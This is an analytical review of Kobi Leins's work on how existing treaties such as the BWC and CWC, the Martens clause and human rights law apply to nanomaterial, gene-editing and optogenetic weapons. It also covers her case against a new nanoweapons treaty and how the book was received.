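Leins argues that both conventions forbid gene editing as a weapon. She reasons that Cas9 is part of a bacterium, so its hostile use is a hostile use of biological matter under the BWC. A purified enzyme is not obviously a "microbial or other biological agent", but the member states have agreed at review conferences that the treaty also covers the components of such agents. If a virus carries the editing tools into the body, the BWC applies for the same reason as in optogenetics. Leins also cites research from 2017 in which nanoparticles replaced the virus, and thinks both conventions would cover hostile use of that method.

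Leins argues that the CWC prohibits weaponising Cas9 because enzymes are not alive, Cas9 is "a type of chemical", and the treaty clearly prohibits weaponising any chemical. The last premise is too broad, since explosives are chemicals and the CWC does not prohibit them. The CWC's application to Cas9 depends on whether the enzyme fits the treaty's definition of a toxic chemical, a question Leins does not examine.

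Cas9 meets most of that definition. The treaty covers chemicals of any origin, and its lists include ricin, a protein from castor beans. Cutting DNA is also a chemical action on a life process. Whether Cas9 can cause death, incapacitation or permanent harm depends on the edit. Cas9 prepared to damage a gene that the body needs would meet the definition. An edit that changed only a person's eye colour would grossly violate that person, but a government could deny that it caused "harm" in the treaty's sense. For inherited edits, a lawyer would have to argue that a chemical given to a parent can harm a child not yet conceived. The wording allows that reading, but no court has tested it.

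Leins extends her conclusion to plants, animals and synthetic organisms, and says that both treaties would forbid any hostile genetic modification. For crops, this is true only of the BWC. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's authority for the CWC, notes that the CWC's definition leaves out herbicides because it mentions only humans and animals. A chemical that edited the genes of an enemy's wheat would fall outside it for the same reason. The BWC has no such limit, and would also cover microbes bred to destroy fuel or building materials, which the US military has discussed, according to Leins's sources. The BWC applies whether or not an organism is natural. When scientists built a working poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, the purpose test applied to it as to any other virus.

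Leins also has a simpler argument against inherited edits, based on customary law. The rule against superfluous injury allows only suffering that serves a military objective, and harming a soldier's future children does nothing to defeat the soldier. Her parallel claim about optogenetics, that any permanent change to the brain would break the rule, is weaker, because bullets and shell fragments often damage brains permanently and remain lawful.

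The thesis also suggests that a weapon aimed at people with a particular genetic marker could satisfy the principle of distinction because it would be precise. This confuses precision with distinction, which requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians. Genes don't show who is a soldier, so a weapon that selected people by ancestry would strike both soldiers and civilians, however accurately it worked. Article 36 (2017), a British group that campaigns on weapons, is more careful and lists genetic targeting among the developments that may challenge existing rules.

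### Temporary effects and "non-lethal" weapons

Reversible effects on the brain are the hardest case for Leins. Weapons law developed mainly in response to death and lasting injury, but an optogenetic weapon might frighten or calm soldiers for a few minutes without doing lasting harm. Its defenders could say that this is kinder than shooting the soldiers.

Governments and military writers made the same argument in the 1990s for what they called "non-lethal" weapons. One American paper from 1996 considered infecting people with diseases that would not usually kill them. Robin Coupland, the surgeon behind the SIrUS project, objected that armies would use such weapons together with ordinary ones. A soldier who cannot see or think clearly is easier to shoot, so a "non-lethal" weapon may increase the number of deaths.

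Leins agrees with Coupland and adds her own arguments. She expects that only a few states would have the technology and that their enemies would respond with terrorism or cyber-attacks. This is a reason for caution, but it applies to most advanced weapons and does not make any of them illegal. Her better argument is that the Geneva Protocol, the BWC and the CWC do not refer to permanence, so an army cannot excuse a biological or chemical weapon by promising that the victims will recover. The CWC supports her more strongly than she says, because its definition of a toxic chemical expressly includes "temporary incapacitation".

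The CWC's exception for law enforcement made this less clear for drugs that act on the central nervous system, such as anaesthetics and sedatives. The treaty forbids riot control agents as a method of warfare but permits some police use of chemicals. In 2002 Russian forces used an incapacitating drug to end the siege of a Moscow theatre. In a statement carried by the Lokmat Times, the US State Department said that 129 hostages died and that some countries were using the exception to hide work on weapons.

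In December 2021 the treaty's members voted 85 to 10 to adopt the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021). This decision records their understanding that spraying such drugs into the air is not a permitted form of law enforcement. Switzerland's representative said in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Heinz Walker-Nederkoorn* (2021) that more than 50 states had submitted the draft. Slides by the arms control scholar Dando (2020) quote Russia's position that states should instead first define terms such as "temporary disabling effect" and then formally amend the treaty.

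The decision, made after Leins finished her thesis, supports her view that states can clarify an old treaty without replacing it. It covers only aerosols and police work and does not mention devices that act on the brain by other means. The ten votes against it suggest that clarifying a treaty can be contentious even after people have died.

### The Martens clause

Where the treaties do not apply, Leins turns to the Martens clause and its "dictates of the public conscience". The clause also invokes established custom and "the laws of humanity". Friedrich Martens, a Russian delegate, proposed it at The Hague in 1899 after the conference had failed to agree on a preamble. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology.

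Lawyers disagree about how much legal force the clause has on its own. Theodor Meron, whom Leins quotes, thinks it lets a decision-maker take an "extra step" where the law already provides some basis for a humane result. On that view, the clause helps to interpret other rules. Leins goes further and treats it as a separate source of prohibition. She says plainly that it forbids genetic modification, but she is more hesitant about optogenetics, writing that military uses "may be considered so abhorrent" that the clause would ban them.

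Her main evidence of the public conscience is the international revulsion against blinding lasers. She argues by analogy that temporary changes to brain cells would be unacceptable too. But Protocol IV covers only lasers designed to blind permanently, even though many states wanted to ban every weapon that blinds. If the Protocol shows what the public conscience forbade in 1995, it did not forbid causing temporary blindness. A government could also point out that states needed a treaty to ban those lasers, although the Martens clause was already almost a century old.

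The analogy works better for inherited gene edits, which are permanent and affect people who have no part in the war. Leins supports it by pointing to scientists' caution, including a call by some in 2015 for a pause in clinical editing of the human germline. She acknowledges that they were discussing peacetime medicine, but reasons that if people hesitate to allow such edits with consent, they would hardly accept them as a weapon. This is plausible as a moral judgement, but a group of scientists cannot establish what states accept as law.

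### Human rights law in war

The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights continues to apply in war. This rejected lawyers' earlier view that the laws of war replace human rights law in wartime. In 2004, in its opinion on the wall that Israel was building in the occupied Palestinian territory, the Court added that some questions fall under human rights law, some under the laws of war and some under both, but it did not explain how to tell which questions fall where.

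The Covenant lets a state suspend some rights in an emergency that "threatens the life of the nation", but never the right to life, the ban on torture or the ban on medical experiments without consent. A killing in battle violates the right to life only if it is "arbitrary", and the Court said in 1996 that the laws of war determine whether it is. Leins overlooks this when she writes that using a thermobaric weapon in an enclosed space with people inside would violate the right to life. It would not if the people were enemy soldiers and the attack complied with the laws of war.

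For optogenetics, she relies most on the ban on torture and on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. Two judgments support her:

- In *Antipenkov v Russia* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights found that beating a detainee with rubber truncheons was inhuman and degrading, although it caused no lasting damage to his health.
- In *Selvi v State of Karnataka* (2010), India's Supreme Court ruled against the compulsory use of "truth drugs" on suspects. It described a forcible intrusion into a person's mental processes as an affront to dignity.

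Leins compares optogenetics to those drugs and concludes that all involuntary control of the mind is unlawful. This is convincing for prisoners. An interrogator who used light to produce fear in a captive would be committing torture, even if the fear stopped when the light did. The argument is harder to extend to the battlefield, because both judgments concerned people in custody. The Convention against Torture requires severe pain or suffering, inflicted for a purpose such as punishment or coercion. A weapon that made soldiers drowsy might cause no suffering, and even a bullet, which causes a great deal, is not torture. The Covenant's ban on experiments without consent may fit an untried weapon better, but an army would deny that it was experimenting.

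The right to health raises a similar problem. Leins argues that any tampering with a person's body without consent, including causing temporary blindness, violates this right. Taken literally, this would outlaw every weapon that wounds. The right can limit weapons in war only if the laws of war determine which injuries an army may inflict, and Leins does not say how to combine the right with those laws.

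Leins argues that gene editing violates the right to life, which the UN Human Rights Committee interprets as including a life with dignity. She writes that this right prohibits modifying anyone's genes, in war or in peace. That would forbid gene therapy for a willing patient, so her objection must be to editing without consent, as she says elsewhere. Her argument is also harder to apply to future children. In a 1982 case about 200,000 tons of radioactive waste near the Canadian town of Port Hope, the Committee accepted that living residents might have a claim but, by Leins's account, did not extend the right to later generations.

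Courts have applied the right to life to military attacks. The Inter-American Court found in 2012 that Colombia had violated it by dropping cluster munitions at Santo Domingo without adequate precautions. Leins also cites a 2005 judgment of the European Court on the Russian bombing of civilians in Chechnya. She mistakenly says the Court found the operation careful enough. It found a violation, which supports her argument.

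In both cases a state was using force on its own territory. Human rights treaties are less certain to protect foreign soldiers under fire abroad. In 2021 the European Court held that Russia's obligations under the European Convention did not extend to the active fighting in its 2008 war with Georgia, because neither side controlled the area. On that reasoning, human rights law might not apply to an optogenetic weapon used across a front line, even though Leins considers that law the most relevant to such a weapon.

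Human rights law would matter more in prisons, occupied territory and peacekeeping, where a state has people in its power. Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom already consider it when they review weapons, partly because their forces may use the same equipment for policing.

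## Why the book opposes a nanoweapons treaty, and how it was received

In each of the three cases, existing treaties leave it unclear whether some uses of the technology are legal. States could resolve this by negotiating a treaty on nanomaterials or by agreeing on how to interpret the treaties they already have. Leins prefers the second option. "I actually wouldn't like to have new law," she said in the Carnegie Council interview in May 2022.

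Leins is less absolute in her thesis, where she asks for new treaties to protect the environment in war and accepts that controls on trade in nanomaterials may need new agreements. She also wants states to ban the hostile use of genetic modification explicitly, although she finds that two conventions already forbid it. But she rejects a treaty that covers nanomaterials as a category.

### The two camps

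Leins sorts writers on the subject into two loose camps. Her own camp holds that existing law applies and needs only strengthening, mostly through clearer definitions. In this camp she includes the physicist Jürgen Altmann, the arms control scholar Margaret Kosal and the lawyers Hitoshi Nasu and Thomas Faunce, and she treats Evan Wallach as an ally. The other camp, which includes Braden Allenby, Robert Pinson, Glenn Reynolds and Sean Howard, wants new or heavily revised law.

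Howard's plan is the most ambitious. In a 2002 article for the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, he warned that nanotechnology might produce new weapons of mass destruction or improve existing kinds. He thought the American military's enthusiasm might encourage adversaries to try. He proposed an "Inner Space Treaty", loosely modelled on the 1967 treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of orbit, and attached a draft. Leins calls this a somewhat unrealistic proposal to abolish all uses of nanotechnology. But Howard wrote of "peaceful exploitation" in the passage she quotes, so he apparently meant to allow civilian uses.

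Several of the other writers don't fit their camps well. Wallach thinks states may wish to amend the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) to cover machines that imitate poisons, which would be new law. Nasu and Faunce subtitled their *Nanotechnology and the International Law of Weaponry* (2010) "Towards International Regulation of Nano-Weapons", and they observe that no specific rules cover such weapons comprehensively. Altmann's 2006 book advocates preventive arms control, or limiting weapons before anyone fields them, which may well require new agreements. Leins lists Pinson among those who want new law, but later cites him in support of her view that the old law applies. Reynolds's article is about environmental regulation, where Leins herself wants new law.

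She also illustrates the second camp's thinking with a remark that technology has made the written law increasingly "inadequate or absent", but the remark comes from a general collection of documents on the laws of war, published in 2000, and was not written about nanomaterials. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the two camps suggest. Nearly everyone accepts that some existing law applies, but they differ over which gaps need a formal amendment or a new treaty.

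### The case against a treaty on nanomaterials

Leins's first reason is that size is a poor legal category, one that scientists have struggled even to define. Under the European Commission's 2011 definition, which Leins quotes, a material is a nanomaterial if at least half of its particles, by number, measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in one or more dimensions. The definition covers natural and accidental particles as well as manufactured ones.

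A weapons treaty with this definition would produce odd results. A metal powder with ten particles 50 nanometres wide for every nine that are 1,000 nanometres wide would count as a nanomaterial, because more than half its particles are small enough. Yet each large particle is 8,000 times as heavy as a small one, so the large particles make up more than 99.9 per cent of the powder's mass. A powder made entirely of particles 110 nanometres wide would not count, although it might burn much faster than the first powder or do more harm in the lungs. Soot from an ordinary explosion might count.

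Drafters could avoid this by defining the ban by purpose, as the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) does, instead of by size. But a treaty against the hostile use of toxic nanomaterials would largely repeat the existing bans on poison and chemical weapons, which supports Leins's view that it would add little.

Her second reason is that different uses of nanomaterials fall under different laws, as her three cases show. This is a good argument against a single rule for all uses, but a weaker one against a single framework. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) already works through separate protocols, and states could add another for a particular nanomaterial weapon.

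She also doubts that states would negotiate. She told the Carnegie Council that the CWC took almost a decade, even with the support of industry and many governments. She asks people who call for new law whether they have ever been to a treaty negotiation, and says most have not. At a three-day meeting on new military technologies, one state's representative concluded that his country would never have most of them and would "go back to basic weapons". Such states might gain from a ban, but they could not impose one on the few states that have the technology.

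Finally, Leins fears that calling for a treaty implies that no law applies in the meantime. A government could indeed cite a failed negotiation as evidence of a gap in the law. But drafters know how to guard against this. By Leins's own account, states referred to the 1925 Geneva Protocol in the BWC's preamble partly so that nobody could argue that the new treaty had replaced the old one. A treaty on nanomaterials could confirm the existing bans in the same way.

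### Clarifying the old treaties

Leins instead proposes that states declare, at their regular treaty meetings, that the BWC and the CWC cover materials of any size. The parties to each convention hold a review conference about every five years. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take into account a later agreement between the parties about its meaning, so a declaration that all of them accepted would carry legal weight. The BWC's members used this method for their 2011 statement on hostile use.

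Leins endorses a rather strong version of this, in which each conference would confirm that the bans cover all novel materials "even if there are arguments" that a particular material falls outside the treaty's definitions. Such a declaration would settle the matter where a definition is unclear, but extending the bans to a material that plainly falls outside the definitions would change the treaty, and a state that disagreed could reply that it had never ratified the change.

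For the CWC, she relies heavily on the Scientific Advisory Board, a group of experts who advise the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In 2008 the Board noted that some nanomaterials are more toxic than coarser powders of the same substance, and in 2014 one of its working groups recommended monitoring the field. In its report to the 2018 review conference, the Board wrote that nanoparticles carrying a chemical or biological agent would be "a type of delivery system", and that both conventions would therefore ban them.

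Leins treats this sentence as evidence that the OPCW regards nanomaterials as within its mandate. The sentence does support her, but only for the easy case of a particle that carries an agent the treaties already ban. It does not settle whether a particle that is harmful in itself is a toxic chemical, or whether a machine that imitates a poison is a chemical weapon. The Board also did not give the point much prominence, since the only recommendation about delivery technologies in the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2018) concerns drones.

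The same report contains better examples of the kind of clarification Leins wants. The Board advised that if the CWC lists a chemical, the listing should also cover versions of the molecule with different isotopes or a different spatial arrangement. States could treat smaller particles of a listed chemical the same way. The Board also repeated an earlier recommendation that the words "produced by synthesis" should cover any process designed to form a chemical, including biological processes. The need to repeat it suggests that states are slow to turn scientific advice into an agreed interpretation.

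The advice does not bind states, so Leins tries to strengthen it with an argument Margaret Young and Sebastian Sullivan made about the International Court of Justice's 2014 judgment on Japanese whaling. They argue that states which have long cooperated under a treaty acquire a duty to keep cooperating. Leins applies this to the BWC and concludes that states which have accepted scientific advice must continue to do so when the materials are nanoscale. The judgment does not go that far. The Court held that Japan should give "due regard" to certain recommendations of the whaling commission and its scientists, and a government can consider advice carefully and still reject it.

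### What the conferences did

The review conferences have not taken the route that Leins proposed. The 2018 CWC conference, which received the Board's sentence about nanoparticles, ended without an agreed final document. The next one, in May 2023, also ended without one. According to CBW Events' *The closing of the Fifth Review Conference and some reflections* (2023), delegates could adopt only a report recording that they had found no consensus. The dispute was about Syria, not nanomaterials. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Russia and Syria denied that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons and opposed the OPCW team that identifies those responsible for attacks.

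The Board's attention had also shifted to other technologies. The executive summary of its advice to the 2023 conference, OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2023), highlights artificial intelligence, 3D printing and biotechnology but does not mention nanomaterials. The closest reference is a remark that methods of enclosing drugs for delivery could help to treat victims of chemical weapons. In OPCW (2024), the Board asked the secretariat to consider hiring experts on artificial intelligence and synthetic biology.

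The BWC has no comparable board. Its 2011 review conference noted that biology and chemistry were converging but did not mention nanomaterials. Scientists who met in 2015 to prepare for the next conference warned that nanoparticles had made biological agents easier to deliver. Leins hoped the 2021 review conference would act, but the pandemic delayed it until late 2022. States did not agree on the usual article-by-article declaration, where a statement on nanomaterials would naturally have gone. Instead, they set up a working group on strengthening the treaty, whose subjects included verification and scientific advice.

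States can still act outside these conferences. In 2009 Kosal complained that states had not updated the CWC's lists of chemicals since 1997, but they added several nerve agents in 2019 and adopted the decision on aerosolised drugs by vote in 2021. Because the CWC's annual meeting can decide by vote, it may offer Leins a better route than a review conference where one government can block the outcome. But states made both decisions after people had died, and nobody is known to have died from a nanomaterial weapon.

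### Secrecy and inspections

Even a perfectly clear interpretation of the law would not show whether states obey it. Leins expects weapons reviews to produce a body of interpretation that later reviewers can use. That requires governments to carry out reviews and let others read them, but few publish theirs. She told the Carnegie Council that a US centre that develops nanomaterials for defence admits only people with security clearance, and that she did not know whether anyone oversaw its work.

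The lack of inspections under the BWC makes this worse. *Nanoweapons = chemical weapons?*, a Foresight Institute forum post, suggested classing nanotechnology weapons as a large kind of chemical weapon, since the CWC already has inspectors and a new treaty would take much more work. That would help only with materials that fit the CWC's definition. Inspectors would also struggle with small quantities. In 2018 the OPCW board noted that many facilities make highly active toxic chemicals, such as drug ingredients, in amounts below the level that states must declare.

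Leins accepts that limits on quantity will not work well for materials nobody can see. She proposes that the CWC's members revise their inspection procedures and perhaps draw up a list of prohibited materials at the nanoscale. Such a list would make size legally relevant again, but only for particular substances. For example, silver could remain unrestricted in bulk while the list covered silver particles below the size at which they become toxic. This seems consistent with her argument, because the particles would be listed for their toxicity.

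Only a treaty can oblige states to declare their research and admit inspectors, which is a reason to support one, but inspections are the part that states would be least likely to accept. Negotiations on an inspection protocol for the BWC collapsed in 2001. Governments could take the more modest step of publishing their legal reasoning without the technical details. In 2017, the campaign group Article 36 asked states to share their interpretations of the CCW protocols as they apply to nanomaterials. In her recommendations to armed forces, Leins does not ask them to publish even a summary of a weapons review, which is surprising because so much of her plan depends on the reviews.

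### Recommendations to scientists, governments and armed forces

Leins gives her most detailed advice to scientists, who she says should know the basic law, use consistent definitions and share what they learn about toxicity with defence ministries. She supports a Red Cross proposal that every university course in the life sciences and chemistry include at least one compulsory session on the hostile use of research. She also wants the Red Cross's earlier appeal to life scientists repeated for people who work on nanomaterials. In the interview, she also recommended protection for whistleblowers.

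Much of this advice concerns dual-use research. Leins points out that lawyers usually use "dual-use" for technology with both civilian and military uses, while life scientists use it for legitimate research that someone could misuse to threaten the public. In 2007 an American advisory board on biosecurity found that the scientists' definition covered almost all of biology, so it proposed a narrower class, "dual-use research of concern", for work that scientists can reasonably expect someone to misapply directly.

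Leins wants a similar framework for nanomaterials. One of her examples is research on virus-like nanoparticles that find and treat cancers, since a particle that can carry a drug to chosen cells might also carry a poison. The test would flag this research because the misuse is easy to foresee. It would work less well for a new particle whose toxicity nobody has measured, and Leins worries most about unknown toxicity. Reviewers would need to measure the particle's toxicity before they could say whether the research was of concern.

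Governments should name nanomaterials in their official statements and pass the domestic laws that the treaties require. Many have ratified the BWC without passing those laws. In 2004 the UN Security Council also obliged every state to deny chemical and biological weapons to terrorists and other private groups. Leins, who has seen how much work this takes, told the Carnegie Council that complying with the CWC requires legislation, import and export controls and policing, and that small states often lack the staff. Asked how to improve compliance, she said that nearly every answer depended on money.

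Leins advises lawyers to learn the science and look beyond their own specialism before calling for new rules. Her advice to armed forces is the thinnest. She tells them to talk regularly to scientists and learn from civilian regulators, and warns that secrecy prevents outside experts from checking the military's findings. She found only one study of how military nanomaterials might affect health. Soldiers who handle these materials every day may be the first harmed, so a request for such studies would have been more useful than a general call to communicate.

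### Reception

Initial searches found no independent review of the book in a law or arms control journal. Four academics endorsed Leins's book (2022) on the publisher's page, but publishers choose endorsements to help sell a book.

Hilary Charlesworth, a judge of the International Court of Justice, called the book legally sophisticated and practical. Nancy Connell of Rutgers University recommended it to experts who need information from another field. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London called it authoritative. Robert McLaughlin, an Australian specialist in the law of armed conflict, praised Leins for bypassing old conflicts between human rights lawyers and lawyers of war. His praise is generous, because Leins leaves open how human rights law and the law of war fit together when an army wounds someone.

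At least three of the four had connections with Leins or her work. Leins thanks Charlesworth in the thesis as a role model and relies on her writing about non-binding rules. Lentzos worked at the university where Leins was a visiting fellow. McLaughlin co-edited a 2014 collection that Leins cites in support of her position. Such connections are normal in a small field and do not make the praise insincere, but an independent reviewer would have more reason to check whether the thesis's mistakes, such as describing tungsten as radioactive, remain in the book.

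The Carnegie Council interview was also friendly. The interviewer, Anja Kaspersen, had recently written an article with Leins and called the book "fascinating and sobering". Leins said that academics had told her to use more academic words and that a map of existing law was not an academic project. She wanted a tool that people outside universities could use.

The podcast series was about artificial intelligence (AI), which Leins said was outside the book's scope. She pointed out that software that predicts useful drugs can also predict poisons. She thought the BWC and the CWC would still cover such poisons but accepted that others might disagree. The OPCW board raised a related concern in 2023, when it advised close monitoring of how quickly AI could help people design toxic chemicals not listed in the CWC. Leins also expects armies to combine nanomaterials with other technologies, while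 experts on different treaties rarely talk to one another.

The hardest question came from the ethicist Wendell Wallach (not the judge Leins cites), who said that states were violating even basic rules with impunity and asked why he shouldn't be pessimistic. Leins replied that she would not have written the book without hope, and that enough informed people cared about the problem to start a conversation. She expected these technologies to reach the battlefield eventually, and when they did, she wanted "something in writing that says it's covered by international law".
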